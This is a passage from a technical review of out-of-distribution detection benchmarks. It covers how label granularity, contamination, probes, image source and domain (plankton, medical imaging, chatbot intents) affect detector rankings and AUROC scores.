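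This version assumes independent input variables and constant sensitivity throughout the region. Long and colleagues call it a conceptual extension, not a full account of how deep networks train. The bound also grows without limit as $p_m$ approaches zero. This matters for OOD detection because the bound gives no guarantee about how a classifier responds to images unlike any in its training set, such as sketches if it never saw one during training.

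### One dog class or a hundred

For the ImageNet Dogs experiment, Long and colleagues counted 126 dog classes in ImageNet-1K, a few more than the usual count of 118, and picked 100 at random. They trained one ResNet-50 to distinguish the 100 breeds. They trained a second with the same 100 breeds merged into a single dog class and 99 non-dog classes added, so that both networks had 100 classes. Then they tested whether each network could separate the 100 breeds it had trained on from the 26 it hadn't.

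The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three training runs, with ranks in brackets. The last column shows how the network with breed labels does on a far test, which uses 20 ImageNet classes that aren't dogs. SCALE is a newer method related to ASH, and Relation scores an image by its similarity to training images.

| Detector | Unseen breeds, one dog class | Unseen breeds, 100 breed classes | Non-dogs, 100 breed classes |
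|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 50.7 | 76.3 (1) | 93.5 (10) |
| Energy | 52.2 | 76.2 (2) | 97.8 (2=) |
| ODIN | 52.6 | 75.4 (3=) | 96.5 (7) |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 50.3 | 75.4 (3=) | 98.0 (1) |
| SCALE | 51.5 | 74.3 (5) | 97.8 (2=) |
| MSP | 51.4 | 74.0 (6) | 95.2 (8) |
| Relation | 52.1 | 73.8 (7) | 97.0 (6) |
| DICE | 51.0 | 71.5 (8) | 97.3 (4) |
| ASH | 52.1 | 69.3 (9) | 97.2 (5) |
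| GradNorm | 50.1 | 58.9 (10) | 94.3 (9) |

With a single dog class, every detector performs close to chance, so ranking detectors by this column would be meaningless. Five other methods that change the training did no better, scoring 50.0% to 53.0%. The result also did not depend on which breeds Long and colleagues held out, since three other random splits gave averages between 48.2% and 51.9%.

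Changing the labels raised the ten scores by 21 points on average. With breed labels, the best and worst detectors are 17 points apart, or 7 without GradNorm. For most of these detectors, the score depended far more on how finely the training images were labelled than on the choice of detector.

But the two networks differ in more than their labels. The one with breed labels trained only on dogs, so all its features could specialize in dogs, while the other also had to learn 99 unrelated classes. A follow-up on all of ImageNet-1K is better controlled, because Long and colleagues kept the same images and replaced each label with its parent category. The best detection score then fell on every test set, which supports their view that the labels themselves matter.

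The last two columns allow an unusually clean comparison of near and far foreign classes. They share the same network and known images, and all the images come from ImageNet-1K, so the columns differ only in the meaning of the foreign classes and any visual differences that come with it. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.1, or about 0.2 when results are averaged over the three random splits. Much of the change comes from relative Mahalanobis, which drops from first to last. Without it, the correlation is 0.55.

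Relative Mahalanobis may have dropped because it subtracts an image's distance to the training set as a whole. A picture of ice cream is far from dogs in general, so the subtraction may remove much of the evidence that the picture is out of distribution. Ten detectors on one architecture can't establish a general rule. But closeness in meaning changed the detectors' ranking here with no contribution from image source, which few of the other benchmarks can show.

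The network with breed labels also detected non-dogs better than the network with the merged class did (95.2% against 81.1% for MSP). Long and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that objects without any breed information are easy to tell from dogs. A simpler explanation is that the two tests have different known classes. The first network had to separate new objects only from dogs, while the second had to separate them from dogs and 99 other kinds of object, which is harder.

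### New objects and new styles

Labels can also describe different properties of an image. Each image in DomainNet has two labels, one for the object and one for the style, such as clip art or painting. Long and colleagues trained networks on 300 objects in five styles, using either the object or the style as the label. They tested each network on 50 new objects in the known styles, and on the known objects in a sixth style.

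Networks trained on styles couldn't detect new objects, which fits the theory. MSP scored 51.0% to 51.7% with these networks, depending on which style was left out of training, and 73.1% to 76.3% with networks trained on objects.

The results for new styles are less consistent. The table shows AUROC in percent and the object classifier's accuracy on the new style.

| New style | Accuracy on it (%) | MSP, object labels | MSP, style labels | Nearest neighbour, object labels | Nearest neighbour, style labels |
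|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 14.5 | 80.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 53.9 |
| Infographics | 21.9 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 90.3 |
| Clip art | 61.7 | 53.0 | 84.5 | 73.7 | 83.9 |

MSP with object labels is near 50% only for clip art, which the classifier mostly recognises. It would be near 50% in every row if style were purely a covariate for an object classifier. Long and colleagues conclude that quick drawings also shift within the Semantic Difference Space, and that a network can't both generalise to a style and detect it. But they have no independent measurement of that space for a deep network, and they infer the shift from the same detection and accuracy results it is supposed to explain.

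MSP's behaviour is mostly sensible under Averly and Chao's rule that a detector should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong. Under that rule, MSP should flag most of the quick drawings and accept most of the clip art.

The nearest-neighbour detector scored 73.7% on clip art with object labels, 21 points more than MSP, so the network's features evidently contain information about style that its confidence doesn't reflect. On quick drawings with style labels, the detector's score had a standard deviation of 18.9 points between training runs. Long and colleagues attribute this to how style labels arrange the features, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the detector did well on the other two styles with style labels.

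They conclude that the choice of OOD classes matters more than the choice of detector. That is true for the dogs but not for infographics, where switching from object to style labels raised the average score of the ten post-hoc detectors by about 5 points but lowered the scores of three of them. On the style-trained network, the detectors' scores ranged from 50.9% to 90.3%. The detector can matter just as much on standard benchmarks. With a Vision Transformer on NINCO, the ten scores ranged from 35.9% to 87.5%.

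### A probe that has seen the answers

Long and colleagues wanted to tell whether a low score on an existing benchmark comes from the detectors or from the network's features. Their OOD Separability Probe (OSP) is a small linear classifier. They freeze the trained network, take half of the OOD images and an equal number of ID images, and train the probe to tell the two apart from their features $\phi(x)$. The OSP score is the probe's AUROC:

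$$S = P\big(g(\phi(x_{\text{OOD}})) > g(\phi(x_{\text{ID}}))\big)$$

Here $g$ is the probe's estimate that an image is OOD. A low probe score suggests that the features differ little between in-distribution and OOD images, so switching detectors won't help much. If the probe scores high and the detectors score low, the features contain information that the detectors don't use. The table compares the probe with the best of the ten detectors on an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50.

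| Test set | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| NINCO | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| Textures | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| New photographs of the known classes (ImageNet-V2) | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| Corrupted photographs of known classes (ImageNet-C) | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| Paintings and other renditions of known classes (ImageNet-R) | 88.5 | 96.4 |

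Long and colleagues consider the plants and Textures too easy for telling strong detectors apart, but still useful as sanity checks. They recommend SSB-hard for further research because its gap is so large.

The probe was trained on labelled OOD images, which no detector has. Its score shows what a detector could achieve if the foreign classes were specified in advance, so closing the 20-point gap on SSB-hard isn't a realistic target for a detector trained only on known classes.

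The probe also detects differences unrelated to class. It separates corrupted photographs of known classes from ordinary ones better than it separates SSB-hard from ImageNet. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that training on ImageNet makes networks sensitive to more than the classes. A high OSP score therefore doesn't show that two sets of images differ in meaning.

Contamination makes the recommendation of SSB-hard more doubtful. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' count, so many of its images contain known objects that even a perfect detector would score only about 79%. The best detector already scores 77.2%. To reach 96.8%, the probe must rank the contaminated images as more foreign than a random ImageNet photograph at least 92% of the time. Some of the gap between the probe and the detectors therefore comes from images that a detector may be right to accept.

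NINCO's lower score may be partly due to its small size. Half of NINCO is only about 2,900 images, which is few for training a probe with 2,048 inputs. The probe's score rose from 89.9% to 93.6% when Long and colleagues trained it on 50% of the OOD images instead of 10%.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes an invalid test on which a linear probe scored perfectly. The supposed OOD class was memos in a collection of scanned documents, but the network had trained on memos, and they were still in the data used to fit the detectors. The probe, which had access to the labels, separated memos from the other documents perfectly because the network had learned to make that distinction. Mahalanobis scored 55.5%, and a new detector under study scored 32.6%, far worse than guessing. After the network was retrained without memos, the two detectors scored 93.7% and 91.1%.

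Balachandran turns this into a warning sign, which appears when labels allow near-perfect separation but every detector that doesn't use them has an AUROC below 65%. The sign appeared in 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and one of 32 clean ones. Across 24 standard pairs of datasets, it appeared once, for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard but not contaminated in this way. The sign is a good reason to check a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong with it.

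### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a more radical conclusion from the same kind of failure. Long and colleagues would leave out foreign classes that the classifier can't perceive. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for finding unknown ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is foreign depend on a ratio:

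$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

Training on known classes provides no information about the numerator, so detectors use proxies. Feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier's choice among known labels is uncertain.

The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrates both failures with small networks. One classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis scored an AUROC of 53.7%. Another, trained on automobiles and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

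The dogs in the first example are a harder case for Long and colleagues' criterion than the merged breeds. A detector that accepts a husky under the label "dog" is correct, but one that accepts a dog as a cat is wrong, and any user would want a warning. The criterion treats both images as unsuitable OOD data because neither shifts within the Semantic Difference Space. Leaving out the dogs would make the benchmark look better but hide a real weakness of the system.

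Larger networks have the same problems to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on ID and OOD features, which they call an oracle. Even with the largest network they tested, a Vision Transformer pretrained on a huge collection of images, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear score can separate features that a linear one can't. Long and colleagues' probe gained up to 2.6 points when they made it nonlinear.

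A second part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the difference between ID and OOD. Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for a given OOD set, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and the plants. Nobody can tell which directions to keep without knowing the OOD classes. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to choose them from ID data alone, but on Vision Transformers they performed little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance.

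Adding an explicit "other" class helps only with foreign classes similar to its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Pretraining on more classes does help. In their comparison of 54 networks, scores on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the "unknown" classes, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

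Li and colleagues argue convincingly that these detectors answer the wrong question, but the answers can still be useful. New classes often come with unusual features and uncertain predictions, and with breed labels most detectors reached 70% to 76% on unseen breeds. Li and colleagues also reject generative models. They recommend methods that directly estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution, but they don't present one. Any such method needs some assumption about what the out-of-distribution (OOD) images will be. Balachandran accepts their argument and describes the memo problem as complementary to it, since removing a known class from the OOD set fixes that problem completely.

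### How close a test class may be

No fixed distance in WordNet separates fair tests from unfair ones. If a class labelled out-of-distribution is a subclass of a known class, such as "husky" when "dog" is known, the detector should accept it, and a score near 50% is the correct result. Such classes contaminate some benchmarks. For example, the rainbow lorikeet is one such class in SSB.

A sibling of a known class is out of distribution, but whether a network can detect it depends on how finely the training labels divide that part of the hierarchy. ImageNet-1K's labels are very uneven. They separate many dog breeds, so a network has to learn what distinguishes breeds, and a low score on an unseen breed is at least partly due to the detector. They include sea lions but no comparable range of seals, which probably explains why the best detector on NINCO accepted nearly all the Galápagos fur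 seals, although a network trained on the finer labels of ImageNet-21K could recognise them. The fur seal result reflects the labels much more than a low score on a new dog breed does.

The user also decides what counts as OOD. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, where a model of individual breeds would rate any dog as far more unusual than any cat. That rating doesn't help someone who wants to find other animals. In the related paper *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time. They divide ImageNet-21K by degree of shift instead of drawing a single line between ID and OOD.

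The most direct way to check a particular benchmark is to train two networks on the same images, one with coarse labels and one with fine labels, and score each foreign class on both, as was done for the dogs. If a class is detectable only with the fine labels, its low score on the coarse network is due to the labels. If it is hard to detect on both networks, but a probe can separate it and its images contain no known objects, the detectors are more likely the problem.

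## Plankton, medical images and text, where experts set the distances

WordNet is little help with plankton larvae, tumour cells or requests to a bank's chatbot, so benchmark builders decide themselves which out-of-distribution classes count as near. Their rules tend to mix meaning with appearance, image source or practical importance.

### Plankton from one bay

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, used DYB-PlanktonNet, a collection of images of plankton and drifting particles from Daya Bay in southern China. They divided its 92 classes into three groups and added a fourth from ordinary datasets:

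| Group | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 54 classes | Plankton that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish, which can clog the cooling system of a power plant |
| Near-OOD | 26 classes | Rarer or less important organisms related to the ID classes in form or ecology |
| Far-OOD, bubbles and particles | 12 classes | Bubbles, flocs, fish eggs, severed crustacean limbs |
| Far-OOD, general | 7 datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, MNIST, Textures, Places365, Tiny-ImageNet |

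The split between ID and near-OOD was based largely on importance for monitoring, so the near-OOD classes vary widely in their distance from the ID classes. Two types of calanoid copepod (a small crustacean) are near-OOD while two others are ID, which is the kind of sibling split that ImageNet-X uses. Bryozoan larvae are also near-OOD, though they belong to a different phylum from copepods. At the other extreme, "Cyclopoid Type A with egg" is ID and "Cyclopoid Type A" is near-OOD, so only the eggs separate them. Training may teach the classifier to detect eggs, because its labels also separate calanoids with eggs from other calanoids, but a biologist might not want a cyclopoid flagged as OOD for lacking them. Fish are split by life stage, with larvae in near-OOD and eggs in far-OOD.

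The benchmark has two advantages over most of the ImageNet ones. The near classes and the particles come from the same collection as the ID classes, which limits differences in source. Han and colleagues also trained every network from scratch on the ID classes, so no network had seen the foreign organisms in pretraining.

They tested 22 post-hoc detectors, each on up to nine networks, with three training runs per network. Their main tables show each detector on its best network. ViM leads on the near classes (96.26%) and the particles (97.57%), while Mahalanobis is marginally ahead on the general datasets (99.98% against 99.97%). But they picked the networks by their test scores, which favours detectors whose results vary a lot with the network. Keeping the network fixed is fairer, so the table gives AUROC in percent for some of the detectors on a ResNet-50, with ranks among all 22 in brackets.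 GEN is a generalised entropy of the softmax output.

| Detector | Near | Bubbles and particles | General datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 94.85 (1) | 94.93 (2) | 98.27 (5) |
| GEN | 94.62 (2) | 92.28 (8) | 73.19 (14) |
| ViM | 94.01 (4) | 97.02 (1) | 99.98 (1=) |
| Energy | 93.83 (7) | 90.35 (13) | 60.31 (17) |
| MSP | 93.39 (9) | 92.22 (9) | 81.44 (11) |
| Mahalanobis | 85.55 (16) | 93.26 (4) | 99.98 (1=) |
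| ASH | 53.95 (20) | 46.26 (21) | 28.73 (21) |

The energy score separates unfamiliar plankton from familiar plankton far better than it separates digits and street scenes from plankton. OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 results show the same reversal to a lesser degree. In both cases, it occurs mostly with scores that depend on the last layer.

Han and colleagues publish the full scores for each network, so the Spearman correlation between the near ranking and each far ranking can be calculated:

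| Network | Detectors | Near and particles | Near and general |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | All 22 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| | 19 with near AUROC above 70% | 0.54 | −0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | All 22 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| | 18 with near AUROC above 70% | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| DenseNet-121 | All 20 tested | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| | 18 with near AUROC above 70% | 0.51 | −0.10 |

Replacing the near classes with bubbles and particles, which are further in meaning from copepods, leaves much of the order intact, but replacing them with images from other collections scrambles it. This suggests that image source affects the order more than distance in meaning does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody has measured whether a bubble or a bedroom is further in meaning from a copepod, and some of the "far" particles are pieces of crustaceans. Four of the seven general datasets also differ in resolution, since their images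 were about 30 pixels wide before Han and colleagues enlarged them to 224.

Detector rankings on ImageNet do not predict rankings on plankton. For the 17 detectors that OpenOOD v1.5 also tested on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the two rankings on near classes have a correlation of 0.02. ASH led on ImageNet but performs close to chance on plankton, while the nearest-neighbour detector rises from 15th of OpenOOD's 19 to first. With a DenseNet-121, however, ASH scores 91.86% on the same near plankton classes, so its failure depends on the combination of detector, network and data. ViM's lead is also less secure than the headline result suggests, because on the near classes it ranks first with the DenseNet-121 but 14th with the ResNet-18.

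The error rates here depend heavily on which class is treated as positive. With the DenseNet-121 and the near classes, OpenMax wrongly accepts 89.04% of foreign organisms when set to accept 95% of the ID ones, the second-worst result of 20 detectors. But it wrongly flags only 17.32% of the ID organisms when set to catch 95% of the foreign ones, the third-best result. Han and colleagues prefer the first measure for monitoring because valuable plankton are rare in the raw images and users can't risk losing them.

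They also compared classifier accuracy with AUROC, using five detectors on four networks. The Spearman correlation was 0.667 for near classes, 0.609 for particles and 0.248 for the general datasets, but the last was not statistically significant. One of the networks, a Vision Transformer, had an accuracy of 90.49%, about five points below the rest, and may account for much of the trend.

### Three medical benchmarks

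*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) builds three benchmarks from 14 medical datasets and tests 24 post-hoc detectors on them. Each benchmark is named after its in-distribution dataset.

| Benchmark | What the classifier does | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Sorts cells in stained tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither | Same tumour type, other scanners | Other tumour types, from humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with different stains |
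| PhaKIR | Names the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, or reports none | Smoke in the picture | Other instruments and other operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3 | Separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by one type of brain MRI | Another scanner, another type of MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

Gutbrod and colleagues normally classify images as near-OOD because their content differs, but they also do so when a covariate shift is so large that they expect the classifier to fail. CT scans of OASIS-3 subjects are near-OOD for that reason, even though the diagnoses still apply. Far-OOD images come from another medical application or another part of the body.

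Unlike OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, OpenMIBOOD rewards a detector for flagging altered images of known classes. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that hospitals often have too little data to train a classifier that works with every scanner, so a warning about a new scanner is useful. A detector can therefore raise its score by recognising an image's source, which most of the ImageNet benchmarks are meant to prevent.

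The near and far rankings of the 24 detectors agree closely on MIDOG and OASIS-3 but not on PhaKIR, with Spearman correlations of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.18, calculated from the published scores. Changing the medical task can affect the ranking more than changing the distance, since the near rankings for MIDOG and PhaKIR correlate at only 0.26. The same four detectors still lead both near rankings: multi-layer Mahalanobis, ViM, plain Mahalanobis and Residual, the part of ViM that ignores the logits.

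These leading detectors did badly on ImageNet. The table compares ranks among the 17 detectors that also appear in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results and gives their near-OOD AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Medical average | Rank, medical near | Rank, ImageNet near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 96.14 | 1 | 17 |
| ViM | 80.74 | 2 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.61 | 3 | 15 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 71.58 | 4 | 14 |
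| ReAct | 58.67 | 7 | 2 |
| ASH | 57.57 | 8 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 52.76 | 13 | 3 |

Over all 17, the correlation is −0.43, so choosing a detector for a hospital by its place on the ImageNet leaderboard would have been worse than choosing at random. Gutbrod and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own comparison with ImageNet. They suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which could make the clusters in feature space more compact and help feature-based scores. They measured a smaller spread of pixel values (about 0.15 for MIDOG and PhaKIR against 0.226 for ImageNet) but leave the explanation to future research.

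### A new scanner or a new tumour

MIDOG allows a direct test of another explanation, because some of its domains change the scanner but not the tumour type, and others change the tumour type but not the scanner. The table gives AUROC in percent for six of these domains.

| What differs from the ID images | Domain | Mahalanobis, several layers | ViM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 1b | 98.56 | 58.97 | 51.71 |
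| Scanner | 1c | 99.82 | 60.48 | 55.02 |
| Tumour type | 5 | 71.50 | 61.97 | 60.16 |
| Tumour type | 7 | 73.78 | 50.65 | 53.71 |
| Both | 2 | 99.56 | 69.06 | 56.70 |
| Both | 6a | 98.95 | 61.78 | 54.09 |

The winning detector recognises images from a new scanner almost perfectly, but images of a new tumour type only moderately well. Its score hardly changes when images from a new scanner also show a new tumour type. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to its use of early layers and warn that its results may mislead. It also has an advantage over the other detectors because it learns how to weight the layers from validation images that include OOD examples from the same near-OOD datasets as the test. The other detectors use these images only to tune a few settings, if at all.

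The other 23 detectors average between 54.3% and 59.7% on domains 5 and 7 alone. With 251 ID crops in the test, sampling error can move a score by a few points, so their ranking is not meaningful.

The theory of Long and colleagues would predict such low scores, because the classifier's labels separate dividing cells from other cells, not one tumour from another. Under OpenOOD's definition, these near-OOD cells could count as ID, since a dividing cell in another tumour is still a dividing cell. A pathologist may still want a warning, but only if the classifier makes more mistakes on the new tumour.

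### When far is harder than near

On PhaKIR, 19 of the 24 detectors did worse on the far sets than on the near sets. MSP fell from 50.16% to 32.51%, well below chance, and even ViM fell from 81.14% to 55.34%.

One of the far sets consists of 1,000 photographs of bowel polyps, only ten of which contain a surgical instrument. The classifier has a "no instrument" class and assigned it to polyp pictures with higher confidence than to ID frames. Gutbrod and colleagues present this as a failure of confidence-based detectors, but "no instrument" is the correct answer for 99% of the pictures. The labels define the task by instrument, so most of this far-OOD set shows a known class in a new setting, even though a surgeon would consider a bowel foreign to a gallbladder operation.

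The classifier made a clearer error on robotic instruments from pig kidney operations. It labelled many of them "grasper", with an average confidence of 94.04%, compared with 79.07% when it predicted that label on ID frames. These instruments really are new, and their features in the network are close to those of graspers.

PhaKIR's ID test set is also narrow, because all its frames come from one operation. The training frames come from four others. If the patient's anatomy or the lighting in the test operation is unusual, every detector will give the ID frames somewhat higher OOD scores, and its AUROC will drop on all the OOD sets.

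OASIS-3 has a different peculiarity. It has only two classes, so for logits $f_1$ and $f_2$ the maximum softmax probability reduces to

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|}}$$

MSP, temperature scaling and GEN all rank the images by the size of the gap between the two logits, and dividing both logits by a temperature doesn't change that order. The three methods therefore get identical AUROCs, 53.50% on the near sets and 78.45% on the far ones. They measure how clearly a scan resembles one diagnosis rather than the other, so they can miss a brain with a large tumour if it clearly resembles one of the two.

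### Requests inside and outside a chatbot's domain

A chatbot's classifier assigns each request to an intent, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. A request is out of scope if it fits none of the intents. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) introduced a collection of such requests, known as CLINC150. Every method tested had trouble recognising them, including those built on BERT, a pretrained language model that classified the known intents better than the others did. Training on more out-of-scope examples tended to help, but they are expensive to collect.

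Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, used service domain to divide out-of-scope requests into near-OOD and far-OOD, so they did not need to compute a distance. For a banking assistant that handles lost cards and balances but not mortgages, "Can I get a mortgage?" is near-OOD because it is still about banking, while "Will it rain tomorrow?" is far-OOD.

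They built two datasets for this purpose and found that pretrained models did poorly on both kinds of request, especially when the intents were finely divided and each had few training examples. This result indicates that both tests are difficult, but not whether they rank detectors the same way. Checking that would require near and far scores for the same set of detectors.

Shared words raise the same problem in text that visual resemblance raises in images. When Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues looked for the causes of the errors, they examined the keywords that near requests share with known intents. "My card was stolen" and "Can I change the picture on my card?" are quite different requests, but both contain the words "my card". A model that accepts the second as a known intent may be reacting to the words or to the topic. To separate these two causes, a benchmark would need near requests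 that avoid the vocabulary of the known intents and far requests that use it.

### Choosing a detector for each dataset

If the best detector changes with the data, one option is to predict it for each new dataset. *M3OOD* (2025) does this for video, with frames and optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next) as input. It uses meta-learning to learn from results on earlier datasets which detector suits a new one. It describes each detection task by the outputs of a pretrained multimodal model and hand-designed statistics of the data, and uses the similarity between tasks to select a detector without first testing the candidates on the new task.

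*M3OOD* reports better selections than eleven alternatives across twelve pairs of test datasets, with a statistically significant improvement in ranking. A better average rank may still mean only a negligible gain in AUROC. The datasets are also all video, so they offer little evidence about still images and even less about medical ones.

The approach assumes that similar tasks favour the same detector. For MIDOG, the best choice depends on whether future foreign images will come from the same scanner, because a detector that is nearly perfect in one case is mediocre in the other. A selector can only account for this if its description of the task includes the foreign images, which requires already having a sample of what the detector is supposed to find.
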